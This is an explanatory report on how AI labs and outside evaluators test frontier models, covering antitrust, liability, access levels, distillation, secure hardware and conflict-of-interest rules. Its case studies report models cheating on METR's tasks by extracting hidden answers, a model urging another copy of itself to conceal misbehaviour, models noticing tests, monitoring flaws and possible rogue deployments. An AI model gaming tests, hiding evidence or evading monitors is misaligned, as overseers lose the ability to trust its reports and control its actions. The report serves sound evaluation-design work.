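In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety questions. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools, and called this a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems is standard in the industry, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic then said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking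 and safety evaluations.

That exception is useful but vague, because coding tests and safety tests can use the same prompts, and the same score can go into a safety report or help a product team decide what to fix next. It was also only a public statement, which Anthropic could withdraw. Despite the dispute, the two labs published the results of their tests on each other's models a few weeks later, but they had made separate arrangements for those tests. An agreement should state that it overrides the ordinary terms, and name the accounts and staff it covers.

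Cloud computing companies handle this more simply, through their standard terms. Amazon Web Services lets customers, including competitors, test its services and publish the results if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test. They must also let Amazon test the customers' products and publish the results, even if their own terms forbid it. AI labs could adopt the same clause. Other labs could then test their released models without negotiating first, but would still need a separate agreement to test unreleased ones.

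Chinese labs would also need exceptions from Anthropic and OpenAI before they could test those companies' models as Musk proposes. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies are based, and OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China. Anthropic and OpenAI could more easily test Chinese labs' models after release, because many Chinese developers publish their weights.

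### Antitrust law

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit isn't about testing. But The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that three of the companies had also privately discussed a joint standards body. Days before the suit, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lawyers have good reason to be nervous about such talks, because even a weak lawsuit can force companies to hand over their emails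 about them.

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two labs that test each other's models and then make their own release decisions restrain trade very little. An agreement that nobody launches until its competitors approve is much riskier, because it lets competitors hold back supply together. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would be unsafe, and the court rejected the argument.

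Issuing a misleading safety warning can also break the law. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes safety codes for boilers. In 1971 a member of its boiler committee, who was also an executive at a leading maker of boiler safety devices, helped draft an official letter suggesting that a new device from a smaller company, Hydrolevel, was unsafe. The executive's firm then used the letter to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. An industry body that passes on labs' warnings about each other could also be held liable, so it should first have someone without a stake repeat the test.

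Labs can lower their antitrust risk by barring testers from discussing prices, customers or future products, and by each recording that it alone decides when to release its models. Under a US law on joint research, companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing a joint research agreement pay only ordinary damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if they later lose an antitrust case over it. A safety-testing agreement might well qualify.

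The labs' leaders disagree about whether they need more than this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Altman is probably right about a test that two labs run on released models. The case for a waiver is stronger if the labs want to agree to delay models.

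### Liability once a warning is on file

Musk says that a lab would face enormous liability if it ignored a competitor's warning and released the model. The threat of liability is meant to enforce the scheme without a regulator. Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and a dated warning from an expert competitor would be among the strongest evidence of that. The warning could also persuade a jury to add punitive damages.

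The threat of liability for ignoring a warning also gives labs a reason to avoid being tested. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and the developer won't find it alone. Without a warning, victims might win in court 30% of the time, so the flaw costs the lab $30 million on average. If the lab ignored a warning, they might win 80% of the time, and the average cost would be $80 million. A warned lab will therefore pay for a $40 million fix, which spares the public $100 million of expected harm. But that is $10 million more than the lab would expect to lose if it were never warned, so a lawyer who looked only at the lab's costs would advise against the test.

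Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable because the first lab to join creates a paper trail that labs staying out avoid. A rule for all labs would remove that disadvantage. The argument is strong, but Ehsan overstates how safe it is to stay out. Labs' own tests already leave records, and courts don't always excuse a company for failing to check for problems. In 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although most tug owners didn't provide them. If cross-lab tests proved cheap and effective, a lab that refused them might face a similar argument.

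If the tester publicly calls a competitor's model dangerous and is wrong, it could also be sued for false advertising or for damaging the competitor's business. In their agreement, the labs can promise not to sue over findings made in good faith, and can let the developer file a written answer to every warning so that a court later sees both the warning and the answer. They can't sign away the rights of people a model injures. If they route every report through lawyers to keep it out of court, as cyber insurers have done with details of break-ins, the engineers who need to fix the model may not get to read it.

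## Deciding how much of the model and its methods the evaluator may see

More access lets an evaluator check more claims about a model, but an evaluator that competes with the lab could also copy more of it. It helps to start with the claim being checked and work out what access that requires. An evaluator can find out whether a model refuses dangerous requests by using it as a customer would, but it needs the training records to find out whether training rewarded deception.

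### The access levels

| Access level | What an evaluator can establish | What a competitor could learn or copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the product behaves for customers | Answers it could use as training data |
| Queries with outer safeguards off | What the model does when no filter steps in | Answers that the filters normally block |
| Raw chain of thought | Whether the model cheats knowingly or suspects a test | Worked reasoning, which is better training data than answers alone |
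| Fine-tuning (a little extra training on new examples) | Whether safeguards come off easily, and whether the model has hidden abilities | A version adapted to the competitor's own purposes |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and whether results hold up without the lab's help | The whole model |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded bad behavior, and when it first appeared | Methods for building the next model |
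| Incident files | What the model and the lab's staff did when something went wrong | Weak points in the lab's security, and material for sales staff |

Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add outer safeguards, which are separate programs that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some outer safeguards for the other's tests in 2025. To learn what a model could do if misused, an evaluator also needs a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

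Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that having both the helpful-only and released versions lets the evaluator measure the safeguards. If the helpful-only version gives useful answers to 80 of 100 dangerous questions and the released version to 4, the safeguards are preventing most of the dangerous answers. If the helpful-only version gives useful answers to only 5, the model knows little about the subject, and the test hasn't shown whether the safeguards would hold for a more capable model.

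Some evaluators also want next-token probabilities, the numbers from which a model picks each piece of its answer. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time. An evaluator that asked it 100 times would typically misjudge that rate by 4 or 5 percentage points, but could read it directly from the probabilities. But the probabilities can reveal a model's design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of output to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

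Fine-tuning a model can reveal dangers that querying it does not. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

The case for giving evaluators access to training records is that a finished model may show no trace of what happened earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that during one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator with access to checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during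 training, can track such a change and look for its cause.

Some dangers come from the lab's own systems. During its three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing one setting made the monitoring software mislabel an AI agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure.

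A competing lab can do most useful tests with the first three levels of access. The weights and training records are a lab's main assets, so it makes sense to leave tests that need them to evaluators that don't build competing models.

### Why ordinary queries have commercial value

Even a customer's access can help a competitor, because distillation needs only a large set of questions and the stronger model's answers to them. Collecting these answers is much cheaper than making training data from scratch. Suppose a lab wants 100,000 worked solutions to hard problems. At $100 each, human experts would charge $10 million. If a solution takes 5,000 tokens and the stronger model costs $25 per million tokens, the model's 100,000 solutions cost $12,500. Some of them will be wrong, but the lab can often filter those out.

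Raw chain of thought is more valuable still, because a weaker model trained on it can learn how to reach an answer. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's models, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths. The open model was already good at maths, and a leading lab would gain less from the same data. But an evaluator that asks 500 questions ten times each collects 5,000 transcripts, so a lab can't tell a safety test from small-scale distillation by the number of queries alone. The risk of distillation is one reason labs hide the raw chain of thought from customers.

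Distillation has also become a dispute between governments. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Labs do routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, and distillation isn't illegal in itself. The US objects to unauthorised copying, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

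How much Chinese labs have gained from distillation is also disputed. An unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either view would justify some caution about giving a competitor thousands of free queries.

### What each side needs to hide

The evaluator has secrets too, most importantly its test questions, which the lab must not train on. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem.

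Under their definition, there is a privacy problem if either the evaluator or the lab needs something that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if this is true of both sides. What a side needs can be a fact or an assurance, such as proof that the other side is keeping to the agreement.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret biology questions. It needs to know whether any of them appeared in the model's training data, since a model that had seen the answers would score too high, but the lab wants to keep that data private. The lab also needs to know that the evaluator is running the agreed test and isn't collecting answers for distillation. The surest way to check is to read the queries, but that would reveal the secret questions to the lab.

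Evaluators may want to hide their methods as well as their questions, so that a lab can't recognise a test and treat it differently. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the case of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full pollution controls only then. A lab wouldn't need such software, because it knows which account belongs to the evaluator and could give that account a safer version of the model than customers get. Labs could label each version with a code that reveals nothing about its design, although the evaluator would still have to trust the label. After release, the evaluator could also repeat some of its queries from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers.

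Deciding how much access to give is harder when labs test each other's models, since each lab has both a model and a set of tests to protect. A lab's tests reveal which dangers it has found in its own models and how it measures them, and a competitor might learn as much from that as from the answers.

There is a reasonable case against hiding tests from the lab. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the lab could instead give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the lab already knows. As a practical compromise, the evaluator can explain its general method beforehand and keep the questions secret.

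### Technical ways to protect both sides

| Method | Does it protect the lab? | Does it protect the evaluator's tests? | Have frontier labs used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-hosted access | Yes for the weights, but it doesn't stop distillation | Only if the lab doesn't record the queries | Yes, routinely |
| Query logging | It helps to catch large-scale distillation | No | Yes, it comes easily with lab-hosted access |
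| Secure rooms | Yes, except for what people remember | Usually not, since the lab owns the computers | Yes, on-site work began in 2026 |
| Sealed hardware | Yes, if only scores come out | Yes | Researchers have built an early proof of concept |

With lab-hosted access, the model runs on the lab's machines and the evaluator sends queries through an API, so the lab can record them. Some labs offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of their queries. But Bucknall and colleagues say it isn't clear that evaluators get this option, or that they could check whether the lab had kept its promise. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 in 2024, it used what it calls a "semi-private" set of tasks and kept its fully private set off OpenAI's servers. If a model's weights are public, evaluators can run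 it on their own machines without sending the lab any queries.

Query logs help the lab but disadvantage the evaluator. The neutral third party that keeps the sealed copy of the logs could also tell the lab whether the evaluator stayed within the agreed limits. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a similar intermediary but warn that labs would have to give up some control.

Secure rooms are common in other industries. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable office at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, reviewers can read the other side's source code on a secured computer, under rules that forbid taking copies away and require a record of every inspection. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI labs, including company-owned devices and checks on any notes that leave the building. The lab should also seat evaluators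 away from unrelated work, because access rules don't stop them from overhearing conversations.

A lab may worry about the knowledge evaluators leave with, but its own employees leave with more. California, where many American frontier labs are based, bans most non-compete clauses, so employees can move straight to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators could pose less of this risk than employees if the evaluators' contracts include a strong cooling-off period.

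Sealed hardware is meant to run a hidden test on a hidden model. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the owner shouldn't be able to read. It works roughly like this:

1. The lab encrypts its model and the evaluator encrypts its questions.
2. The enclave loads a testing program that both sides have inspected.
3. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the program, so each side can check that it is the right one.
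4. Each side sends its key to the enclave, which runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as a score.

A score out of 500 carries about 9 bits of information, far too little for distillation. But an evaluator that receives only a score can't see how the model reached its answers, so it may not notice if the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, as some models do. Sealed hardware therefore suits simple question sets much better than long tasks or red-teaming.

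The technology is also immature. Andrew Trask and colleagues built a proof of concept in 2024, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it could run only benchmarks and that the evaluator could see the model's architecture. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from the enclaves of modern Intel and AMD server chips. They needed physical access to the machine, which a lab would have if it hosted the test. Using a neutral data centre would deny the lab that access, but the lab would have to send its weights there. For now, evaluators and labs rely on APIs, secure offices and contracts.

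### One evaluator with access to four labs

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast each company was progressing.

METR investigated whether AI agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop. Outsiders couldn't have answered this with the public models alone, because the answer depends on each lab's internal models and monitoring.

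The process limited what the labs could learn about each other. METR wrote a private report for each lab, and each lab decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public version. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That made it easier for competitors to take part, but readers can't tell which lab has the weakest monitoring. Any lab could also have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. METR admits that it offered this option partly to keep good relations with the companies.

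METR also has internal rules to stop one lab's secrets reaching another, including six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing it can see its answers. METR warns staff that even saying it has no access to a model can help people work out by elimination which models it does have. It also warns them about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. These rules should prevent most accidental leaks. But someone who has seen how several labs work can't forget which methods worked best, and may later join one of those labs.

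### METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could read the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its harness. OpenAI also answered questions about the model and described internal incidents, under a non-disclosure agreement.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither number reliable. An evaluator that received only a score from a sealed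 test might have reported the higher number without knowing about the cheating.

METR learned things from the incident information that its own tests might have missed. In one type of incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared such cases, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. That conclusion depends on OpenAI having shared a fair selection, which METR couldn't check through an API. METR also warned that if future models seem better behaved, they may only have learned to evade the monitors. Checking for such evasion would require access to the lab's internal systems.

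### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic has given an outside evaluator the broadest access of any lab so far. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and could use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). To study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training compute, benchmarks, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks.

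METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup.

Anthropic told METR that its heavy redactions to the published report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, because the data that best shows how a lab is speeding up its research is also what a competitor would want. Anthropic says it generally shows evaluators information it can't publish, such as compute and training information, and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Readers then have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so the evaluator's ties to other labs matter more.

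Anthropic also gave METR the private version of its August 2026 risk report, and this access led to some disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's narrower first phase

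OpenAI's first big experience with on-site evaluators came after the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries to review, and spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on AI help with the analysis. They couldn't query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, so they depended on the files OpenAI gave them. The first set of transcripts proved too limited and they had to ask for a fuller one, which shows why evaluators who work from a lab's files need to ask how the lab selected those files.

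The four agreements OpenAI announced in November fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, and each assessor gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for its task. Mowshowitz quotes much of the announcement:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. For the first stage, OpenAI promised it selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and behavior that the monitors had flagged.
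- Goodfire will get access to the inside of OpenAI's models for its work on training runs.
- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. For six weeks from early December, it can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal only, and read their raw chain of thought.

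Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible.

Giving each assessor a different part limits how much any one of them could leak. But all four assessors may miss a problem that involves two parts. For example, Transluce might find that a test misses a certain kind of deception without knowing whether the training run METR is studying rewarded that deception. The division also doesn't closely follow the assessors' competing interests, since Goodfire, which Anthropic has invested in, will examine the insides of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could reduce the risk of a leak by keeping all of Goodfire's data and analysis on its own machines.

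Charnock and colleagues recommend instead that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk work, plus anything else they ask for unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse and explains it. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Every evaluator should publish this information, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the evaluator looked for a problem and found nothing or didn't have the access to look.

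EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo may now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them if they did.

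## Separating the evaluation from the competing business

A firewall is a set of rules and technical barriers that separates people, money or information on the evaluation side from a competing business. The best-known firewalls are in investment banks. In the late 1990s, their analysts recommended shares to the public while their bankers earned fees from the companies that issued those shares. New York's attorney general obtained emails in which a Merrill Lynch analyst privately disparaged shares the bank was recommending. In 2003, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle cases of this kind. Bankers lost their say over analysts' pay, and compliance staff had to sit in on some conversations between the two groups. The firms also had to spend $432.5 million of the total on research from outside providers chosen by independent consultants.

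A lab that tests a competitor's model needs similar barriers inside the company, while an outside evaluator with ties to a competing lab needs them between itself and that lab.

| Measure | Leak or bias it limits | Cost | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Testers take a competitor's secrets back to product work | The lab's own models lose good researchers for a while | The same names on the test and on a product launch |
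| Recusal | Someone with a tie softens or sharpens a finding | Fewer experts on a small team | Meeting notes and the report's edit history |
| Waiting periods | Evaluators trade leniency or secrets for a job | Harder recruitment | Staff pages and online profiles |
| Limits on working at two labs | One person learns two labs' unpublished methods | Fewer evaluators to go round | Access logs at both labs |
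| Lab staff accompany evaluators | Evaluators see unrelated work | Staff time and less candid interviews | Gaps in the visit records |
| No equity | Evaluators profit when a lab's value rises or falls | Staff must sell shares or stay off the case | Yearly declarations that don't match share records |
| No pay that depends on findings | Evaluators earn more for a welcome result | Very little | A bonus clause, or an unexplained later payment |
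| Pooled funding | A lab stops paying a critic | Someone must collect and share out the money | Side payments, or one evaluator getting all the work on one lab |
| Limits on other business | An evaluator protects a bigger contract | Large consultancies drop out | Client lists and company accounts |
| Separate systems | Files reach product staff | Extra machines and administrators | Logins from the wrong accounts |
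| Need-to-know lists | Secrets spread within the evaluator | Colleagues can't check each other's work | Someone off the list knows a codename |
| Logs | People copy files unnoticed | Someone has to read them | Sudden bulk downloads |
| Deletion | Thieves or later projects get old files | Nobody can recheck a disputed finding | A file turns up after the deletion date |

### People

When a lab tests a competitor's model, its best testers are usually the people who work on the safety of its own models. Under a strict firewall, they would have to stop that work during the test and for some months afterwards. They would also have to report to a manager who isn't responsible for launching products, because a manager with a launch coming up would benefit from knowing a competitor's weak points. Few labs will give up their best safety researchers for half a year. A lab that can't staff a separate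 team should stick to tests that need only ordinary queries.

Recusal can be partial. Bak-Coleman cites the conflict rules of two American heart organisations, which let a panelist with a tie to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an evaluator's employee who owns shares in a competing lab could help write the test questions but shouldn't grade answers or draft conclusions.

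Evaluators' recusal rules tend to focus on the lab they are testing. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) recuses anyone with a financial interest in that lab. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* does the same for anyone with a significant interest, including through a spouse or dependent. Neither policy automatically recuses someone who owns shares in one of the lab's competitors, though Transluce requires staff to report potential conflicts and may recuse them or check their work more closely.

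Waiting periods can be hard to enforce. California bans most non-compete clauses, so its courts might not enforce an evaluator's promise not to work for competing labs for a year. Labs could promise each other not to hire evaluators, but such agreements between employers can break antitrust law.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoids the first problem by putting the penalty on the accounting firm. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI would let an evaluator's staff take any job they liked, but if a lab hired one of them within a year of being tested, the evaluator couldn't assess that lab in the next round. This would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer. It would do less to stop staff from taking secrets to a competitor.

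Anthropic and OpenAI fear that reviewers working inside them could take secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Ideas under discussion in October included having lab staff escort reviewers and barring reviewers from serving two labs at the same time.

A ban on evaluating more than one lab would be fairly easy to accommodate if it applied to individuals, but very disruptive if it applied to organisations. If five labs each wanted three outside organisations and only eight could do the work, an organisation-wide ban would let the labs fill only eight of their 15 places. METR, for example, might have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. The ban would also conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100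 signatories, which calls on every frontier lab to embed several organisations with different expertise.

Accompanying evaluators takes a lot of staff time. Assigning one OpenAI employee to accompany each pair in Apollo's six-person team for its four months there would take a year of one person's work. Charnock and colleagues warn that escorts and background checks may also slow a review down. The effect on interviews is a bigger drawback. The Forum's letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations with lab staff, but few employees will criticise a manager's decision while a colleague listens. A reasonable compromise is to escort evaluators near unrelated research but not in interviews.

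Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators, so that they don't become too friendly with a lab. But rotation gives more people access to the lab's secrets. If a lab replaced a six-person team every six months, 24 people would have seen its work after two years.

### Money

The simplest rules about money ban certain kinds of funding. Apollo Research refuses any payment that depends on its findings. It asks for a fair market fee, but accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Under this rule, an evaluator that hopes to work for every major lab couldn't take an investment from any of them.

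An evaluator paid a fixed fee still hopes for another contract. Suppose a lab pays $1 million a year and the evaluator expects to keep the work for five years. With one-year contracts, a harsh first report puts $4 million of future income at risk. With a three-year contract that the lab can end only for misconduct, the same report puts $2 million at risk. But the lab then can't easily replace an evaluator that does poor work.

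Donations are harder to deal with because they can come from a lab's employees. Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It now works inside OpenAI, and its Anthropic donors have a financial reason to prefer that OpenAI does badly. The gifts had no conditions, and Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control, but losing those donors would still hurt. METR avoids this dependence by refusing gifts from lab employees, but a young non-profit that did so would have to find the money elsewhere.

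Pooled funding would prevent a lab from cutting off payments to a critic. Tech Policy Press sets out a plan for frontier companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry group. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle both accreditation and funding.

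Kalkar and colleagues treat collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems, and distribution is the more delicate one when competitors are paying. If five labs pay equal shares, each lab's competitors fund 80% of its testing. That is harmless as long as the contributors have no say in who tests whom. The Frontier Model Forum is a poor choice to run such a fund because the labs are its members. Contributions should also be compulsory, since American accounting firms stopped funding their overseer when it began to look into them.

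An evaluator's other business can matter more than the fee it earns for evaluations. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it disputed Enron's accounts. Congress later banned accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

The AI Evaluator Forum similarly says that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with frontier labs. Its letter came out on September 18, 2026, the same day Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture sells Anthropic's products to large companies, so it would almost certainly fail the Forum's test. But a strict rule would exclude some of the few firms with enough staff to do this work at scale, and the small evaluators that remained might depend heavily on a few clients or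 donors.

### Information

Separate systems protect a lab only if the evaluator's own security is good. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key for querying public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes nobody got sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

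Stolen data is harder to detect than stolen credits, which show up on a bill that someone will eventually notice. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so only the access logs can reveal the theft. This is a good reason to keep a lab's data on the lab's own machines when the evaluator can work there.

Evaluators can also leak a lab's data through the AI models they use to help read large numbers of transcripts. If an evaluator gives OpenAI's transcripts to Claude through Anthropic's ordinary service, it sends OpenAI's data to a competitor. It could use an OpenAI model instead, but that model would then be helping to judge its own developer. A model with public weights, running on the evaluator's own machines, avoids both problems but may be less capable.

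Need-to-know lists work best when the evaluation addresses a narrow question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which evaluators confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. If a lab claims that its monitors catch 95% of sabotage attempts, the evaluator needs the monitoring records but probably not the plan for the next training run. The list can be too narrow, so evaluators need a way to request more information when they find something unexpected. At Apollo, every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify lowering it.

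A lab that logs file access should notice if a team that normally opens 50 files a day copies 5,000 one night, but it won't notice someone who reads one important document and remembers it. A lab can also give each evaluator a slightly different version of a sensitive document, so that the wording of a leaked copy identifies its source. The differences mustn't affect anything the evaluation relies on.

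It is nearly impossible to prove that an evaluator has deleted every copy of a lab's files, although a signed promise gives the lab grounds to sue if one turns up later. Charnock and colleagues therefore list several possible terms for evaluators' notes, including deletion dates and escrow, in which a third party holds the notes. They also warn that too much lab control over notes and records could undermine the evaluator's independence. Escrow seems the better choice for evidence behind a published finding, because it prevents the lab from destroying the evidence and the evaluator from reusing it.

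### AEF-1 and its critics

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, runs to about 19 pages. Four of its provisions matter most for competitors. Transluce describes requirement 2.3, and Bak-Coleman quotes or describes the others:

- Section 2.2 concerns control. It contains the condition that "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the lab whose model the evaluator tests.
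- Requirement 2.3 obliges evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- Section 2.4 obliges them to disclose potential conflicts clearly. Under item 3, they must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the tested lab holds in them.
- Item 5 of the same section concerns jobs. The evaluator must state whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

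Bak-Coleman's main objection on ownership is that section 2.2 covers only the tested lab. OpenAI could control the finances of an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaking that section. The evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's stake, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid the control. Bak-Coleman's example of a case that needs only disclosure is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in before OpenAI hired it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

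The objection is sound. There is a case for letting evaluators keep small investments from competitors, because few organisations can do the work and readers can take a disclosed stake into account, but these reasons don't justify letting a competitor control an evaluator. The Forum could fix this by adding "or a direct competitor" to section 2.2.

The job question has a similar gap, because "simultaneously" leaves out a job that ended last month, a recent consulting contract and an offer that is still open. The general duty to disclose conflicts may cover some of these, and METR did disclose its staff member's job talks with Anthropic. But an evaluator that wanted to hide such talks could claim to have answered everything on the checklist. It would be better to ask about the past four years and about any job talks during the evaluation.

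Bak-Coleman uses an invented family to show how the gaps combine. A brother and sister start a lab with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with funding from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the lab, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favorable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

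Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 can't stop a lab from using future access to influence a current evaluation. The Forum could address the first problem by requiring more disclosure. The second is harder to fix, because a lab could still refuse to work again with an evaluator who criticized it.

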